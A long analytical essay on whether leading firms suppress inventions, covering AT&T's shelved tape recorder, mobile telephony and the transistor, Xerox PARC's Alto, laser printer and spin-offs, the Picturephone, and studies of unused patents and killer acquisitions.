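The tape recorders that Americans bought after the Second World War descended from a German invention. *A Selected History of Magnetic Recording*, by Engel and Hammar, traces it to Fritz Pfleumer, an Austrian in Dresden who had found a cheap way to put gold-coloured bands on cigarette paper. He used a similar process to glue iron powder to a strip of paper, and received a patent in 1928. The electrical company AEG developed the machine, and the chemical company BASF replaced the paper with plastic. The two companies showed their recorder, the Magnetophon, in Berlin in August 1935, a year after Hickman's trial.

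The 1936 Magnetophon was in some ways no better than Hickman's machine. It recorded frequencies up to about 5,000 cycles per second with its tape running at 30 inches per second, while Hickman's reached 8,000 at little more than half that speed. Both machines had a modest range between the loudest sound and the background noise, a little under 40 decibels.

The German tape was also cheaper and easier to edit. An hour of it cost about a seventh as much as an hour of steel tape for a competing German machine. Editors could cut and glue it, whereas steel tape had to be soldered or welded, which left a gap in the sound. The cost advantage over Hickman's design would have been smaller, because his tape ran at little more than a quarter of the speed of the usual steel-tape machines and used much less metal per hour. Answering machine messages also don't need editing, so steel would probably have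 been good enough for the product AT&T shelved, though it was much less suitable for broadcasting and music.

In 1940, Walter Weber of the German broadcasting service found that adding a rapidly alternating current to the recording signal removed much of the noise and distortion. With this change, the Magnetophon recorded frequencies up to 10,000 cycles per second with a dynamic range of 60 decibels, which made it the best sound recorder in the world.

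AEG showed its Magnetophon tape recorder to General Electric's international subsidiary in 1937, but nothing came of it. General Electric had no telephone business to protect, so AT&T's decision can't be the only reason that tape recording arrived late. MIT Technology Review's *Making Steel Speak* attributes the half-century delay between Poulsen's invention and its widespread use mainly to his choice of solid steel. In a paper for the Audio Engineering Society, Clark (1993) himself attributed the slow growth of magnetic recording in the United States to social and economic factors.

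During the war the American government paid two other organizations, the Armour Research Foundation and the Brush Development Company, to develop recorders for the military. Brush had already sold the Soundmirror. Begun, who led research at Brush, calls it the first commercially successful magnetic recorder made in the United States. AT&T's refusal had left these firms ample opportunity to develop and sell recorders.

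John Mullin, an American army officer, brought high-quality tape recording to the United States. While stationed in England, he had noticed that classical music on German radio at night sounded live. In July 1945 he found the improved Magnetophons at a radio station in Bad Nauheim. He sent home 50 reels of tape and the parts for two machines, which he rebuilt in San Francisco with American electronics. With his help, Ampex, then a tiny company, began making professional recorders, and 3M became the world's leading seller of tape. The Allies had invalidated most German patents, so AEG and BASF did not immediately benefit from the boom.

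AT&T was never the only organization that could record sound on tape, and holding the technology back probably did little to delay the computer disk drive. The more likely loss was a small business in expensive answering machines from the mid-1930s onward. But Begun wrote in 1949 that European companies had been making telephone recorders for many years, and that a Swiss machine, the Ipsophone, was the first to solve the technical problems satisfactorily.

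### Who delayed the mobile telephone?

Wu also lists mobile telephones, fibre optics and fax machines among the technologies that AT&T suppressed or failed to market out of fear. Saunders and Levine go further and write that AT&T suppressed wireless telephony for more than four decades. AT&T did not make every decision out of fear, since it also launched the Picturephone, a video telephone that few customers wanted.

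Their evidence comes mostly from early radio. In 1909 the AT&T engineer John Carty argued for intensive research into wireless because he worried that radio companies would learn to transmit speech well enough to enter the telephone business. In 1926 AT&T agreed with those companies to withdraw from broadcasting, phonographs and films, and to offer them its wire service at reduced rates. In return it received exclusive licences to the two-way wireless telephony patents of General Electric, Westinghouse and the radio company RCA.

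The agreement kept strong competitors away from a technology that might have replaced telephone wires. But Saunders and Levine say only that they "suspect" AT&T left the patents unused to protect its existing equipment and keep new companies out. The agreement also can't explain a four-decade delay by itself, because American patents lasted 17 years from grant, so any patent granted by 1926 had expired by 1943.

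AT&T opened a mobile telephone service for cars in St. Louis in 1946. One powerful transmitter covered the whole city, so each radio channel could carry only one conversation at a time. The following year, engineers at Bell Labs proposed dividing a city into small areas, or cells, each with its own weak transmitter, so that cells far enough apart could use the same channel. In a city with 70 channels, for example, a single transmitter can carry 70 calls. If each group of seven neighbouring cells divides up all 70 channels, each cell gets ten, and a city with 140 cells can carry 1,400 calls.

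A cellular system needed a large block of radio frequencies, which only the FCC could assign. AT&T asked for more frequencies in the late 1940s and again in 1958, but the FCC gave mobile telephones very few and reserved a large part of the spectrum for television. It began to change this policy only at the end of the 1960s. Commercial cellular service started in Chicago in 1983.

For most of that time AT&T could not have sold a cellular telephone service, so the regulator bears most of the blame for the wait before 1970. AT&T's share of the blame grew after that. It hoped to run the new service itself, and competitors such as Motorola fought to prevent another monopoly, which added years to the delay. A company with rivals might also have lobbied harder for frequencies in the 1950s, though that is speculation.

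Other countries did not get cellular service much sooner than the United States. Japan's first network opened in 1979 and the Nordic countries followed in 1981, which suggests that the United States lost a few years. The comparison is imperfect because those countries also had telephone monopolies. Still, the technology was not ready for sale in 1947. A cellular network has to pass a call from one transmitter to the next as the caller moves, and doing that for thousands of people at once took computers that did not exist yet.

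### Why AT&T shared the transistor

Bell Labs built the first transistor in December 1947 and announced it the following summer. A transistor amplifies an electric signal or switches it on and off. The telephone network used vacuum tubes and mechanical relays for those jobs, and both wore out, so AT&T had many uses for a replacement.

The company also licensed the transistor to other firms. In 1952 a firm could get a licence for a $25,000 advance on royalties, and Bell Labs held a course for licensees on how to make transistors. The course mattered because a firm cannot always learn from a patent how to manufacture the invention. Texas Instruments was among the early licensees, and the company that became Sony took a licence soon afterwards.

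AT&T had good reasons to treat the transistor differently from the answering machine. Nobody thought the transistor would make people use the telephone less. AT&T used transistors itself, so it benefited if other manufacturers made them better and cheaper. The radios and hearing aids those manufacturers made did not compete with telephone service.

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T under the antitrust laws and asked the court to separate it from Western Electric. The suit gave AT&T another reason to look generous with its most famous invention. The licensing was voluntary, but it might have been slower or more expensive without the lawsuit.

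### What the 1956 decree changed

The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree that let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license all its existing patents royalty-free, including those unrelated to telephones. The decree also largely confined AT&T to regulated communications, so it could not become a computer or electronics company even where its own laboratory had done the research.

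Electronics was growing quickly anyway, so a count of later inventions would not show what the decree achieved. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) therefore matched each Bell patent exactly on a set of characteristics to patents from other owners that the decree did not affect, then compared how much later innovation built on each group. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, the difference that appeared after 1956 is the effect of the decree.

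In this working paper, free licensing under the decree increased the innovation that built on Bell's patents by 17%. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. This fits the idea that the patents had mainly hindered firms with little to offer in exchange for a licence. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) describe the increase as lasting in the published article.

The gains appeared only outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing doesn't open a closed market unless the authorities also change the structure of the industry. A small firm could now use Bell's patents for free to build a better telephone switch, but it had almost no buyers because AT&T's regional companies bought their equipment from Western Electric.

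In telephone equipment, AT&T's control of the customers protected it better than its patents did. Teece's account of complementary assets would predict this, since an invention is worth little to a firm that can't reach buyers. The history of the answering machine also fits, because other companies built the machines but had to connect them to telephone lines that AT&T owned.

The 17% is an average over the patents AT&T had to license, and it counts inventions without measuring their value. It doesn't show how much the public lost from any product AT&T shelved, or what forced sharing would do to a company that depends on royalties. AT&T could afford to give away its patents because telephone subscribers paid for its research. Bell Labs went on to invent the charge-coupled device, the Unix operating system and the C programming language.

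### Was the monopoly worth it?

AT&T's defenders argue that the monopoly made the research possible. Even Wu, one of its harshest critics, accepts much of this. He credits Bell Labs with seven Nobel Prizes and doubts that a telephone company today would employ a quantum physicist with no boss. On this view, the transistor more than made up for the delay of the answering machine. A competitive industry would have sold answering machines earlier, but its firms might not have paid for years of research on semiconductor physics.

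Researchers were less free than that suggests, at least in the early years. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* calls the laboratory's early commitment to basic research "hit-or-miss." Clinton Davisson, whose electron experiments brought the Labs their first Nobel Prize, had begun with research connected to a patent dispute over vacuum tubes. He had to persuade management to let him follow his own interest.

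Later events give the defence some support. After the government broke up the Bell System in 1984, the laboratory's successive owners gradually cut back its basic research. But they also went through a severe slump in the telecommunications industry, so the loss of the monopoly was not the only cause.

The defence justifies the research better than the restrictions. Telephone bills paid for Davisson's experiments and the transistor, and AT&T could have kept collecting that money while letting customers attach answering machines. Defenders of the ban would have to show that the machines would have damaged the network or cut the revenue that funded the laboratory. AT&T's managers believed the machines would cut revenue, but Americans kept using the telephone after they began buying answering machines in large numbers.

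## Why did Xerox gain so little from the personal computer it invented?

When Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970, it asked the physicist George Pake to build a laboratory equal to Bell Labs, according to History of Computer Communications' *Personal Distributed Computing*. Xerox could afford one. In 1972 it had at least 90% of a $1.7 billion American copier market, the historian David Brock writes in IEEE Spectrum's *50 Years Later, We’re Still Living in the Xerox Alto’s World*. Unlike AT&T, Xerox was free to sell computers. In 1969 it had agreed to buy the computer maker Scientific Data Systems for $900 million in shares.

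Within a few years PARC had given Xerox a personal computer and a laser printer. Xerox made a fortune from the printer. It kept the computer for its own use for eight years, and the version it finally sold was too expensive for most customers. Xerox therefore profited from PARC, contrary to the popular story, but gained little from the computer.

### What PARC built

In the early 1970s, most computer users shared a large machine in another room. Two PARC researchers, Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker, wanted to give each person a small one. They persuaded their colleague Alan Kay to spend most of his group's annual budget on the project. Construction of the first Alto began in November 1972, and it was running by April 1973.

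The Alto's screen showed a full page, and software could switch each of its roughly 490,000 dots on or off separately, so it could display drawings, different typefaces and overlapping windows. The user pointed at things with a mouse. A full screen needed 61,000 bytes of memory, nearly half of what the original machine had, according to Thacker's *Personal Distributed Computing*. Memory was expensive, but PARC's researchers were betting that it would become far cheaper within a decade or so.

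In 1973, Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs developed Ethernet at PARC, a network that connected the Altos through a shared cable. Each machine waited until no other was transmitting, then sent a packet of data labelled with the recipient's address. If two machines transmitted at once, the packets collided, and each machine waited a random time before trying again. The Altos could also send documents over the cable to a laser printer.

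PARC drew on earlier work for some of the parts. Doug Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute had developed the mouse in the 1960s, and PARC based Ethernet partly on ideas from a radio network at the University of Hawaii. The combination was new, as was the number of people who used it for their daily work.

Thacker counts 60 original Altos and about 1,500 of a later, cheaper version. *Y Combinator's Xerox Alto* (2016), an account of a restoration, gives a total of about 2,000. Most went to engineers and scientists inside Xerox, though *Alto* (Thacker, McCreight and colleagues, 1979) also lists secretaries among the regular users. In 1978 Xerox donated 50 machines to Stanford, Carnegie-Mellon and MIT, according to Mac History's *Computer History*, and the Alto also reached the White House. Xerox used a few to test the market, but Computer History Museum's *Xerox Alto* states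 that Xerox never sold one. Xerox used the Alto privately without selling it, much as an AI developer uses an internal-only model.

### The copier that made Xerox rich

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom trace Xerox's handling of PARC back to the 914 copier of 1959, the company's first great success. Xerox was then a small company called Haloid. The 914 made good copies on plain paper, but each machine cost about $2,000 to make. Competitors sold copiers for around $300 and made most of their profit on special paper and supplies, which the 914 didn't need.

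Haloid asked Kodak, General Electric and IBM to be its partner, and all three refused. IBM's consultants, Arthur D. Little, concluded that the machine had no future in ordinary offices. On the usual terms they were probably right, because a typical office copier made 15 to 20 copies a day and few customers would have spent thousands of dollars to do that a little better.

Haloid's president, Joe Wilson, leased the machine instead. A customer paid $95 a month, which covered the first 2,000 copies, and 4 cents for each copy after that. Haloid serviced the machine, and the customer could cancel with 15 days' notice. This moved nearly all the risk to Haloid. If a customer kept copying at the old rate, Haloid would have needed 21 months just to recover the cost of making the machine.

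But offices with a 914 made an average of 2,000 copies a day on it. Over 20 working days a month, that is 40,000 copies and a bill of about $1,615, enough to cover the manufacturing cost in under two months. Haloid, later renamed Xerox, had revenue of $30 million when the 914 came out and $2.5 billion by 1972.

Xerox's managers also learned from the lease what a good product looked like. Xerox made its money on each copy, so they wanted faster machines that broke down less often and had little interest in small, slow ones. A later chief executive, David Kearns, recalled that when a copier was slow, "that was money plucked out of our pocket." Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that managers later judged PARC's inventions by the same standard, looking for expensive equipment that Xerox could make itself, sell to large organizations through its own sales force, and service with its own technicians.

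Xerox soon had to defend its copier business as well. A Federal Trade Commission antitrust case ended in a consent decree that required Xerox to license its patents and to offer its machines for sale as well as on lease. Kodak and IBM, which had turned down the 914, began selling large copiers, and Japanese manufacturers sold the small ones that Xerox had neglected. AT&T kept its telephone customers after its own decree because it controlled the network. Xerox had no similar control over its customers, so an office could replace a Xerox copier with a Canon.

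John Seely Brown, who directed PARC from 1986 to 2000, told The Register (2010) that Xerox had wanted to stay in printers and copiers and was "very protective of their market." He said even PARC's new kinds of printers met much greater resistance when they didn't use skills Xerox's manufacturing engineers already had.

### Why the laser printer succeeded

Gary Starkweather, an engineer at Xerox's older laboratory in New York State, had the idea of using a laser to write a page onto a copier's drum. An ordinary copier projects the image of an original onto the drum. In Starkweather's printer, a rotating mirror swept a laser beam across the drum while a computer varied the beam's intensity, building up the page line by line. The remaining steps were the same as in ordinary copying. His managers doubted that anybody in New York would listen to him, so he moved to PARC.

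The laser printer was an ideal product for Xerox. It used the company's existing machines, sold to the same large customers and produced enormous numbers of pages. Even so, it nearly failed. IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) reports that the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked for bids for five laser printers in 1972. An executive with a background in accounting refused to let Xerox bid because the company stood to lose $150,000 if the printers broke down as often as copiers did, although early tests suggested that printing caused much less wear.

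Two years later, a committee at headquarters was leaning towards a rival design that used a cathode-ray tube, the kind found in old televisions. Jack Goldman, the head of research, commandeered a plane and took two vice presidents to California to see PARC demonstrate the laser printer. The committee chose the laser. Xerox then insisted on building the printer around a new series of copiers, which delayed it until 1977.

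The wait was expensive, but the printer became a large and profitable business. According to IEEE Spectrum, its profits more than repaid everything Xerox had spent on PARC in the first ten years.

### Why the Alto stayed inside

By 1976 about 200 Altos were in daily use, and PARC proposed a version for mass production, the Alto III. Kay recalls that Xerox turned it down on 18 August 1976. The company preferred a design from its office-products group in Dallas, which was selling a stand-alone word processor.

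Xerox's computer subsidiary, Scientific Data Systems, never found a way to compete with IBM, and in 1975 Xerox decided to close it, at an estimated loss of $1.3 billion. This probably affected the Alto decision a year later, though Kay says only that there was no capital. Xerox also had no group responsible for turning PARC's prototypes into products until about 1975. Researchers had assumed that somebody would pick up their work.

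In 1977 PARC gave an elaborate demonstration to Xerox's managers from around the world at a conference in Florida. By all accounts they were impressed, but nothing happened. The next year PARC built the Notetaker, a portable computer that fitted under an aeroplane seat. Larry Tesler, one of its developers, spent a year flying around the country to show it to executives, who made promises and referred him to other executives.

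Xerox's case looks different from Kodak's and AT&T's. Kodak's managers knew that digital cameras would replace film, and an AT&T executive wrote down his fear of recorders. The PARC staff who spoke to IEEE Spectrum in 1985 mostly blamed distance, poor organization and executives who did not understand computers. An office full of Altos didn't obviously threaten copiers either, since people connected to a laser printer printed more than ever.

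The Alto III might also have been a poor product in 1976. According to Thacker, an Alto cost about $18,000 to build at first and $12,000 after a redesign. The Computer History Museum gives $12,000 as the cost of the first machine and thinks a commercial version might have sold for $40,000. Some engineering departments would have paid that, but not the millions of people who later bought personal computers. By waiting, Xerox probably lost only modest sales but several years of experience with paying customers.

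### The Star reached the market and failed there

Xerox merged its Dallas office-products division into the copier operations in 1978, then revived the division the following year under Don Massaro, who had come from a disk-drive company. Massaro quickly backed the product that became the Star, and Xerox began shipping it in April 1981.

The Star improved on the Alto in several ways, including a screen designed to look like a desktop, with small pictures for files, folders and printers. Most personal computers still use this arrangement. Thacker writes that the Star's designers had aimed for high performance at extremely low cost. But Xerox charged $16,995 for a workstation. A three-user system with a network and shared printer cost more than $100,000, only about half of which was for the workstations. Customers couldn't add equipment or software from other companies, and the Star had no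 spreadsheet.

Xerox eventually released a personal computer, the Star, rather than suppressing the invention, but it did too little to commercialize it. Four months after the Star's release, IBM introduced its own personal computer, which was much cruder but soon far more successful.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom trace nearly every feature of the Star's launch to the copier business, including the complete system, the direct sales force and the large corporate customers. But Xerox didn't offer the Star on a cheap lease, as it had the 914 copier. Anybody could try a 914 for $95 a month and return it if nobody used it, whereas a company had to spend $100,000 to find out whether its staff liked the Star. A similar lease would have been harder to design for a computer, which doesn't produce anything as easy to charge for as a photocopy.

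David Liddle, who led the Star's development, gave a reasonable defence of selling whole systems. He told Chesbrough and Rosenbloom that everyone made the entire system because there were no standards to build on and no packaged software to buy. He was talking about Metaphor, which he co-founded the year after the Star came out, but the point applies to the Star too. Metcalfe had originally planned to sell Ethernet equipment through his own sales force for the same reason. The copier business may explain why Xerox found this approach so natural, but most computer companies of the time would have done something similar.

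### What did Apple take?

Xerox had agreed to show PARC's work to Steve Jobs of Apple, who is famous for taking ideas from it after his visit in December 1979. According to Living Computers, PARC would give Jobs a demonstration, and in return Xerox could buy 100,000 shares in Apple, which was still a private company, at $10.50 each, for a total of $1.05 million.

According to The Register (2013), this seemed a good bargain to Xerox because it expected PARC's technology to remain too expensive for anyone but large institutions. The work wasn't especially secret either. But Adele Goldberg, a PARC researcher, disagreed. She worked on Smalltalk, the programming system with the overlapping windows, and at first refused to demonstrate it to Jobs and his engineers.

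Apple was already working on similar ideas when Steve Jobs visited PARC in 1979. Stanford University's *The Xerox PARC Visit* notes that there were two visits that year, with Jobs on the second, and that several Apple engineers knew PARC's work beforehand. Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project, helped arrange the visits so that Jobs would understand what Raskin was trying to do. In Stanford University's *Jef Raskin on PARC and the Macintosh*, Raskin points out that the visit can't have inspired the project, because Apple had approved it before Jobs went.

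Raskin had his own reputation to protect, but the Los Angeles Times's *The truth about Steve Jobs and Xerox PARC* (2011) partly supports him. Apple had its own graphical display before the visit, and its engineers kept running into problems that PARC had clearly solved. Bill Atkinson, one of those engineers, said he found his own solution rather than copying PARC's, and that seeing one existed gave him the confidence to do so.

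People who were there disagree about which interface techniques Apple invented. In *GUI Discussion :: Jef Raskin Response*, Raskin credits Apple with pull-down menus and with holding down the mouse button while moving an object. In *GUI Discussion :: Bruce Horn Response*, Horn, who worked at both Xerox and Apple, replies that menus in PARC's 1976 version of Smalltalk already worked by clicking and dragging, and that Raskin, as a visitor, had not seen everything.

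The demonstration probably mattered most to Jobs, who became convinced that all computers should work this way. Tesler, who took part in the demonstration, later said that the visitors understood the technology better after an hour than any Xerox executive had after years, according to Mac History's *Did Steve Jobs steal everything from Xerox PARC?*. He joined Apple in 1980, and other PARC researchers followed.

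### Metcalfe's $1,000 licence

Metcalfe had left PARC in January 1979, impatient with Xerox's indecision, and founded 3Com that June to sell networking equipment for personal computers. Xerox licensed its four strong Ethernet patents to him for a single payment of $1,000.

Xerox had thought about this decision, which looks absurd now because the stock market valued 3Com at $17 billion and Xerox at about $13 billion in June 2000. Xerox used many computers from Digital Equipment Corporation and wanted to connect its own printers and workstations to them, which would be much easier if Ethernet became a standard that any company could use. Xerox, Digital and Intel formed an alliance to promote that standard. The licence was not exclusive, so Xerox could still use Ethernet and license it to others.

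3Com also had very little to sell in 1979. IBM's personal computer was two years away, and 3Com did not raise its first million dollars from investors until February 1981. It did best after it started making cards that let IBM's machines share files and printers.

Even 3Com's way of selling the cards came about partly by accident. Metcalfe and his wife had compiled a directory of companies that sold local networks and sold it to hundreds of buyers at $125 a copy. Metcalfe learned from the directory how many independent dealers there were, and 3Com decided to sell through them instead of hiring a large sales force. Xerox would have had little reason to try this, since it already had a sales force and wanted to sell its own computers.

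### How Adobe ended up selling software

John Warnock and Charles Geschke had worked at PARC on Interpress, a language computers use to describe pages to printers, and wanted Xerox to make it an open standard like Ethernet. Robert Adams, the head of the printing division, couldn't see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. After more than a year of debate, Warnock and Geschke left and founded Adobe, where they developed a similar language called PostScript.

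Adobe almost made the same mistake as Xerox. Its founders planned to sell a complete publishing system, with their own computers and printers. Jobs told them he wanted only the software, not their hardware. They refused, but he came back and asked for a licence, and licensing became Adobe's business. The company supplied PostScript and digital typefaces to manufacturers such as Apple and Hewlett-Packard, whose customers could then print the same page on different machines. Investors valued Adobe at more than $15 billion in June 2000.

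Adams may have been right about Xerox's position, as Chesbrough and Rosenbloom concede. A standard that worked on everybody's printers would have helped Xerox's competitors sell printers. Adobe didn't make printers, so it had no printer sales to protect.

### What happened to the other spin-offs

3Com and Adobe were two of 35 companies that took technology out of Xerox's laboratories in the 20 years from 1979. Chesbrough, who compiled the list, counted a company only if Xerox had worked on the technology for at least a year, at least one researcher left with it, and the business was new, so his count leaves out what people from PARC took to established firms. Charles Simonyi, for example, developed the Alto's word processor and later worked on Word at Microsoft.

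Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe six of the 35 in detail. Besides 3Com and Adobe, two others did well. SynOptics intended to run Ethernet over optical fibre, then found that Ethernet could run at high speed over the copper wiring IBM's customers already had. Documentum, which organized large companies' documents, rewrote PARC's software to work on equipment its customers owned.

Metaphor and LiveWorks did badly, and neither changed its plans much. Metaphor's software let office workers search company databases without a programmer's help, but the company sold it only with its own hardware. IBM bought Metaphor in 1991 for less than investors had put in. LiveWorks made an electronic whiteboard that people in different cities could share. The company tried to sell the whiteboard through Xerox's sales force and closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars.

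The pattern is suggestive, but the two scholars chose these companies to illustrate their argument and do not present them as a representative sample. They also warn that crediting a company's success to its business model is circular if that success is the only evidence that the model was good. Some spin-offs tried new business models and still failed.

Chesbrough's statistical study of the whole group, *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* (2003), is a better test. Spin-offs with more venture capitalists on their boards did better financially, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. His interviews suggest this was because Xerox's people looked for customers close to Xerox's own business, while outside investors searched more widely. But the correlations could also arise because venture capitalists pick the companies that look most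 promising, leaving Xerox's own people to run some that nobody else wanted.

### Did Xerox fumble the future?

*Fumbling the Future*, a 1988 book by Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander, argues that Xerox invented the first personal computer and then ignored it. Events from 1976 to 1981 mostly support that claim. Xerox had a working system, hundreds of satisfied users among its employees and some of the country's best computer scientists. But it let divisions in Dallas, California and the copier business argue until it had lost its lead, and Tesler recalled seeing personal computers "happening without us."

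It is much harder to blame Xerox for missing out on the billions that 3Com and Adobe were later worth. When their founders left Xerox, neither company's market existed, and neither team had yet found the business that would make it rich. They found those businesses by talking to customers and partners whom Xerox had no reason to pursue. Brock similarly argues that the Alto's ideas could succeed only once they had moved from a monopolist to the open market for personal computers.

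Still, Metcalfe, a former Xerox employee, foresaw a good deal of this. Before IBM made a personal computer, he was sure that companies would buy them in large numbers. Even without sharing his confidence, Xerox could have asked for some shares in 3Com along with the $1,000, just as it asked for shares in Apple later the same year. A high royalty might have discouraged other companies from adopting Ethernet, but a small stake in one start-up would hardly have done so.

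Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor who consulted for Xerox, told strategy+business that by the late 1980s the company had recognized it was earning too little from its research. Xerox began setting up its own ventures. Their combined sales remained tiny beside those of the copier business, but when one of them, Documentum, went public in 1996, the market valued it at $323 million, and Xerox owned more than 30%.

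## Do leading firms usually shelve inventions, or are these cases exceptions?

The histories of Kodak, AT&T and Xerox can't show how often leading firms shelve inventions, because these cases became famous only after the technology succeeded somewhere else. People remember Sasson's camera because digital photography replaced film. If it hadn't, the camera would be one of many forgotten prototypes, and nobody would blame Kodak for shelving it.

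We can't tell from the famous cases how often shelving an invention is a mistake, because books and magazine articles focus on the shelved inventions that later succeeded elsewhere. Suppose large firms shelve 100 working inventions, and five later make a fortune for somebody else. Anyone who studies only those five will conclude that shelving is always a mistake, even though the managers were right 95 times out of 100. The real share of mistakes might be much higher than in this made-up example. The famous cases also leave out the inventions that leading firms released early, including the ones that flopped.

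### The Picturephone

AT&T's video telephone was one of the most expensive flops. Bell Labs had a prototype by the late 1950s, and AT&T showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964. The same year, AT&T opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. The company then developed a version for offices and homes. Each set needed three pairs of wires instead of the usual one, and an amplifier every mile along the line.

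Commercial service began in Pittsburgh on 1 July 1970, at eight companies. Service in New York was supposed to start at the same time, but problems with the city's telephone network prevented it. Customers paid $150 for installation and $160 a month for 30 minutes of calls, according to TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020).

AT&T expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. Subscriptions peaked at 453 in early 1973, according to Museum of the Fallen, an anonymous website and so a weak source for such an exact number. By the same account, only five sets remained in service in Pittsburgh at the end of July 1974, so the service there had effectively ended after four years. Digital Trends puts AT&T's spending at an estimated $500 million, more than $1 million for each subscriber at the peak. At $160 a month, 453 subscribers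 would have paid less than $900,000 a year.

Price was part of the problem. A video telephone is also of little use until the people its owner wants to call have one too, and hardly anyone did.

If AT&T had cancelled the Picturephone in the early 1960s, it would probably have saved most of the $500 million, and critics would now list the video telephone beside the answering machine as a technology that the monopoly suppressed. Their argument would sound convincing because they could point to a prototype, a rich company and the huge modern market for video calls.

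Single cases, such as one failed early release or Kodak's delay, don't show how often releasing early or waiting fails. To estimate that, researchers have to choose a large set of inventions without regard to how they turned out, then find out what the owners did with them.

### What companies do with their patents

Patents are convenient to study because patent offices list them all, successful or not. In *Used, blocking and sleeping patents*, Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues (2016) surveyed inventors in 20 European countries, Israel, the United States and Japan. They took European Patent Office applications from 2003 to 2005 and picked one inventor at random from each. Between 2009 and 2011, they asked these inventors why their employer had wanted the patent and what it had done with it since. About 20% replied. The main analysis covers roughly 8,100 company patents, some of them still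 pending.

The researchers counted a patent as used if the company had put it into a product or its own production process, licensed it, sold it or founded a new firm on it. By that generous definition, companies used 60.6% of their patents. Another 26.3% were classed as strategic non-use, meaning that the patent was unused and the inventor said blocking competitors had been an important reason for applying. The remaining 13.1% were "sleeping" patents, which the company had neither used nor obtained mainly to block anyone. Large firms left about 44% of their patents unused, with 30% classed as strategic non-use and 14% as sleeping. Both shares were almost twice those at small and medium-sized firms.

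Inventors named blocking rivals as an important reason for 67% of all the patents, including most of those in use, so strategic non-use may not mean that a company shelved an invention to block rivals. These percentages imply that companies left about 39% of their blocking patents unused, and about 40% of the others. The two rates are also nearly equal within Europe and Israel, within the United States and within Japan. If companies often shelved inventions to block rivals, blocking patents should have gone unused more often than the rest. The comparison is crude, since blocking patents may differ from others in value or technology, but it suggests that companies would have left many of these patents unused even if they hadn't wanted to block rivals.

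Torrisi and colleagues give several innocent reasons for not using a patent. A company may find the invention too hard to turn into a product, find no one to license it, or wait for a better market. They also cite earlier research showing that most patents never earn their owners much. The inventors surveyed may not always have known what their employers intended, and those at larger firms were more likely to answer "don't know".

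Harford, He and Qiu's research on American public companies from 2002 to 2022 supports the idea that many unused patents are worth little. They compared the wording of patents with product descriptions to estimate what share of its patents each company used. Companies that used a larger share performed better, but according to ECGI's *Patents that work for a living*, nearly all the gain came from patents that already had a high estimated value when granted. A company therefore gives up little by leaving its low-value patents unused.

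### Do market leaders' patents become products?

An unused patent can still affect other companies. In *Patents to Products*, Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2023) looked for such effects using barcode-scanner records from American shops. The records covered the products of about 35,000 consumer-goods firms from 2006 to 2015. The researchers used text-analysis software to match each patent to the product category its wording most resembled. This let them check whether, for example, a firm that patented more in batteries went on to launch more new batteries.

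On average, a 10% rise in a firm's patent applications in a category was followed by a 0.4% rise in its new products the next year. The rise was about 0.6% for the smallest fifth of firms by sales and 0.3% for the largest fifth. Both of these estimates have wide margins of error, so the gap might be partly chance, though a similar gap appeared when the researchers gave novel products more weight.

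The results on sales and competitors are stronger. After accounting for new products, the researchers found that patents were associated with faster sales growth at the largest firms but not at the smallest. When the leading firm in a category had 10% more patents, its competitors launched about 0.6% to 0.7% fewer new products the next year. The competitors' patents had no clear connection with the leader's launches.

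One would expect this if market leaders patent partly to keep others out. Argente and colleagues give the example of Driscoll's, which controls a third of the American berry market and patents new varieties that it often doesn't sell. A berry breeder might also do this innocently, by patenting several promising varieties and later selling only the best one.

The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which patenting an improved version of a product protects the old one, even if the firm never sells the improvement. The patent lowers the firm's risk of being replaced by a competitor from about 10% a year to just under 8%.

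For example, if a firm earns $1 million a year from its old product, its value is that profit divided by the sum of the interest rate (4% in the model) and the yearly risk of losing the business. That comes to about $7 million without the patent ($1 million divided by 0.143) and about $8.5 million with it. The patent is therefore worth about $1.5 million to this firm and about $150 million to a firm 100 times as profitable, although both face the same patenting costs in the model. Selling the improved product becomes less attractive as a firm grows, because of cannibalization. Sara Moreira, one of the researchers, called that effect "really strong when you're a market leader" in an interview for Kellogg Insight's *How Big Companies Use Patents to Play Defense* (2026).

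Moreira also said that an extra patent costs a large company almost nothing, since it already employs the lawyers. A firm that can patent cheaply will patent more ideas that turn out not to be worth selling, which could weaken the link between patents and products even if the firm has no plan to block competitors. The researchers found that market leaders' patents were less novel than those of other firms and that later patents cited them less often. Such patents might help keep competitors away, but few are likely to cover a suppressed breakthrough.

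The 2023 paper also estimates that 62% of the average firm's patent applications, and more than 80% of those at the largest firms, are strategic. The researchers inferred these shares from a model instead of counting patents. They fitted the model to the data, then calculated how much less firms would patent if the law protected only ideas that they brought to market. The model assumes that every idea improves the product by the same amount, so it cannot account for firms that patent a promising idea and then discover that it is no good. The summary of the 2025 version of *Patents to Products* (Argente, Baslandze and colleagues) repeats the findings on firm size, sales and competitors but not the 62% estimate.

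### Buying a competitor's drug in order to end it

One way to test whether an abandoned project was worthless is to see what happens to similar projects whose owners have no competing product. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) does this for the pharmaceutical industry. A killer acquisition is the purchase of a company to stop work on a product that might have competed with the buyer's own.

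The paper's main example is Questcor, which had a monopoly with Acthar, a hormone drug for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, argued that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge to its Acthar monopoly."

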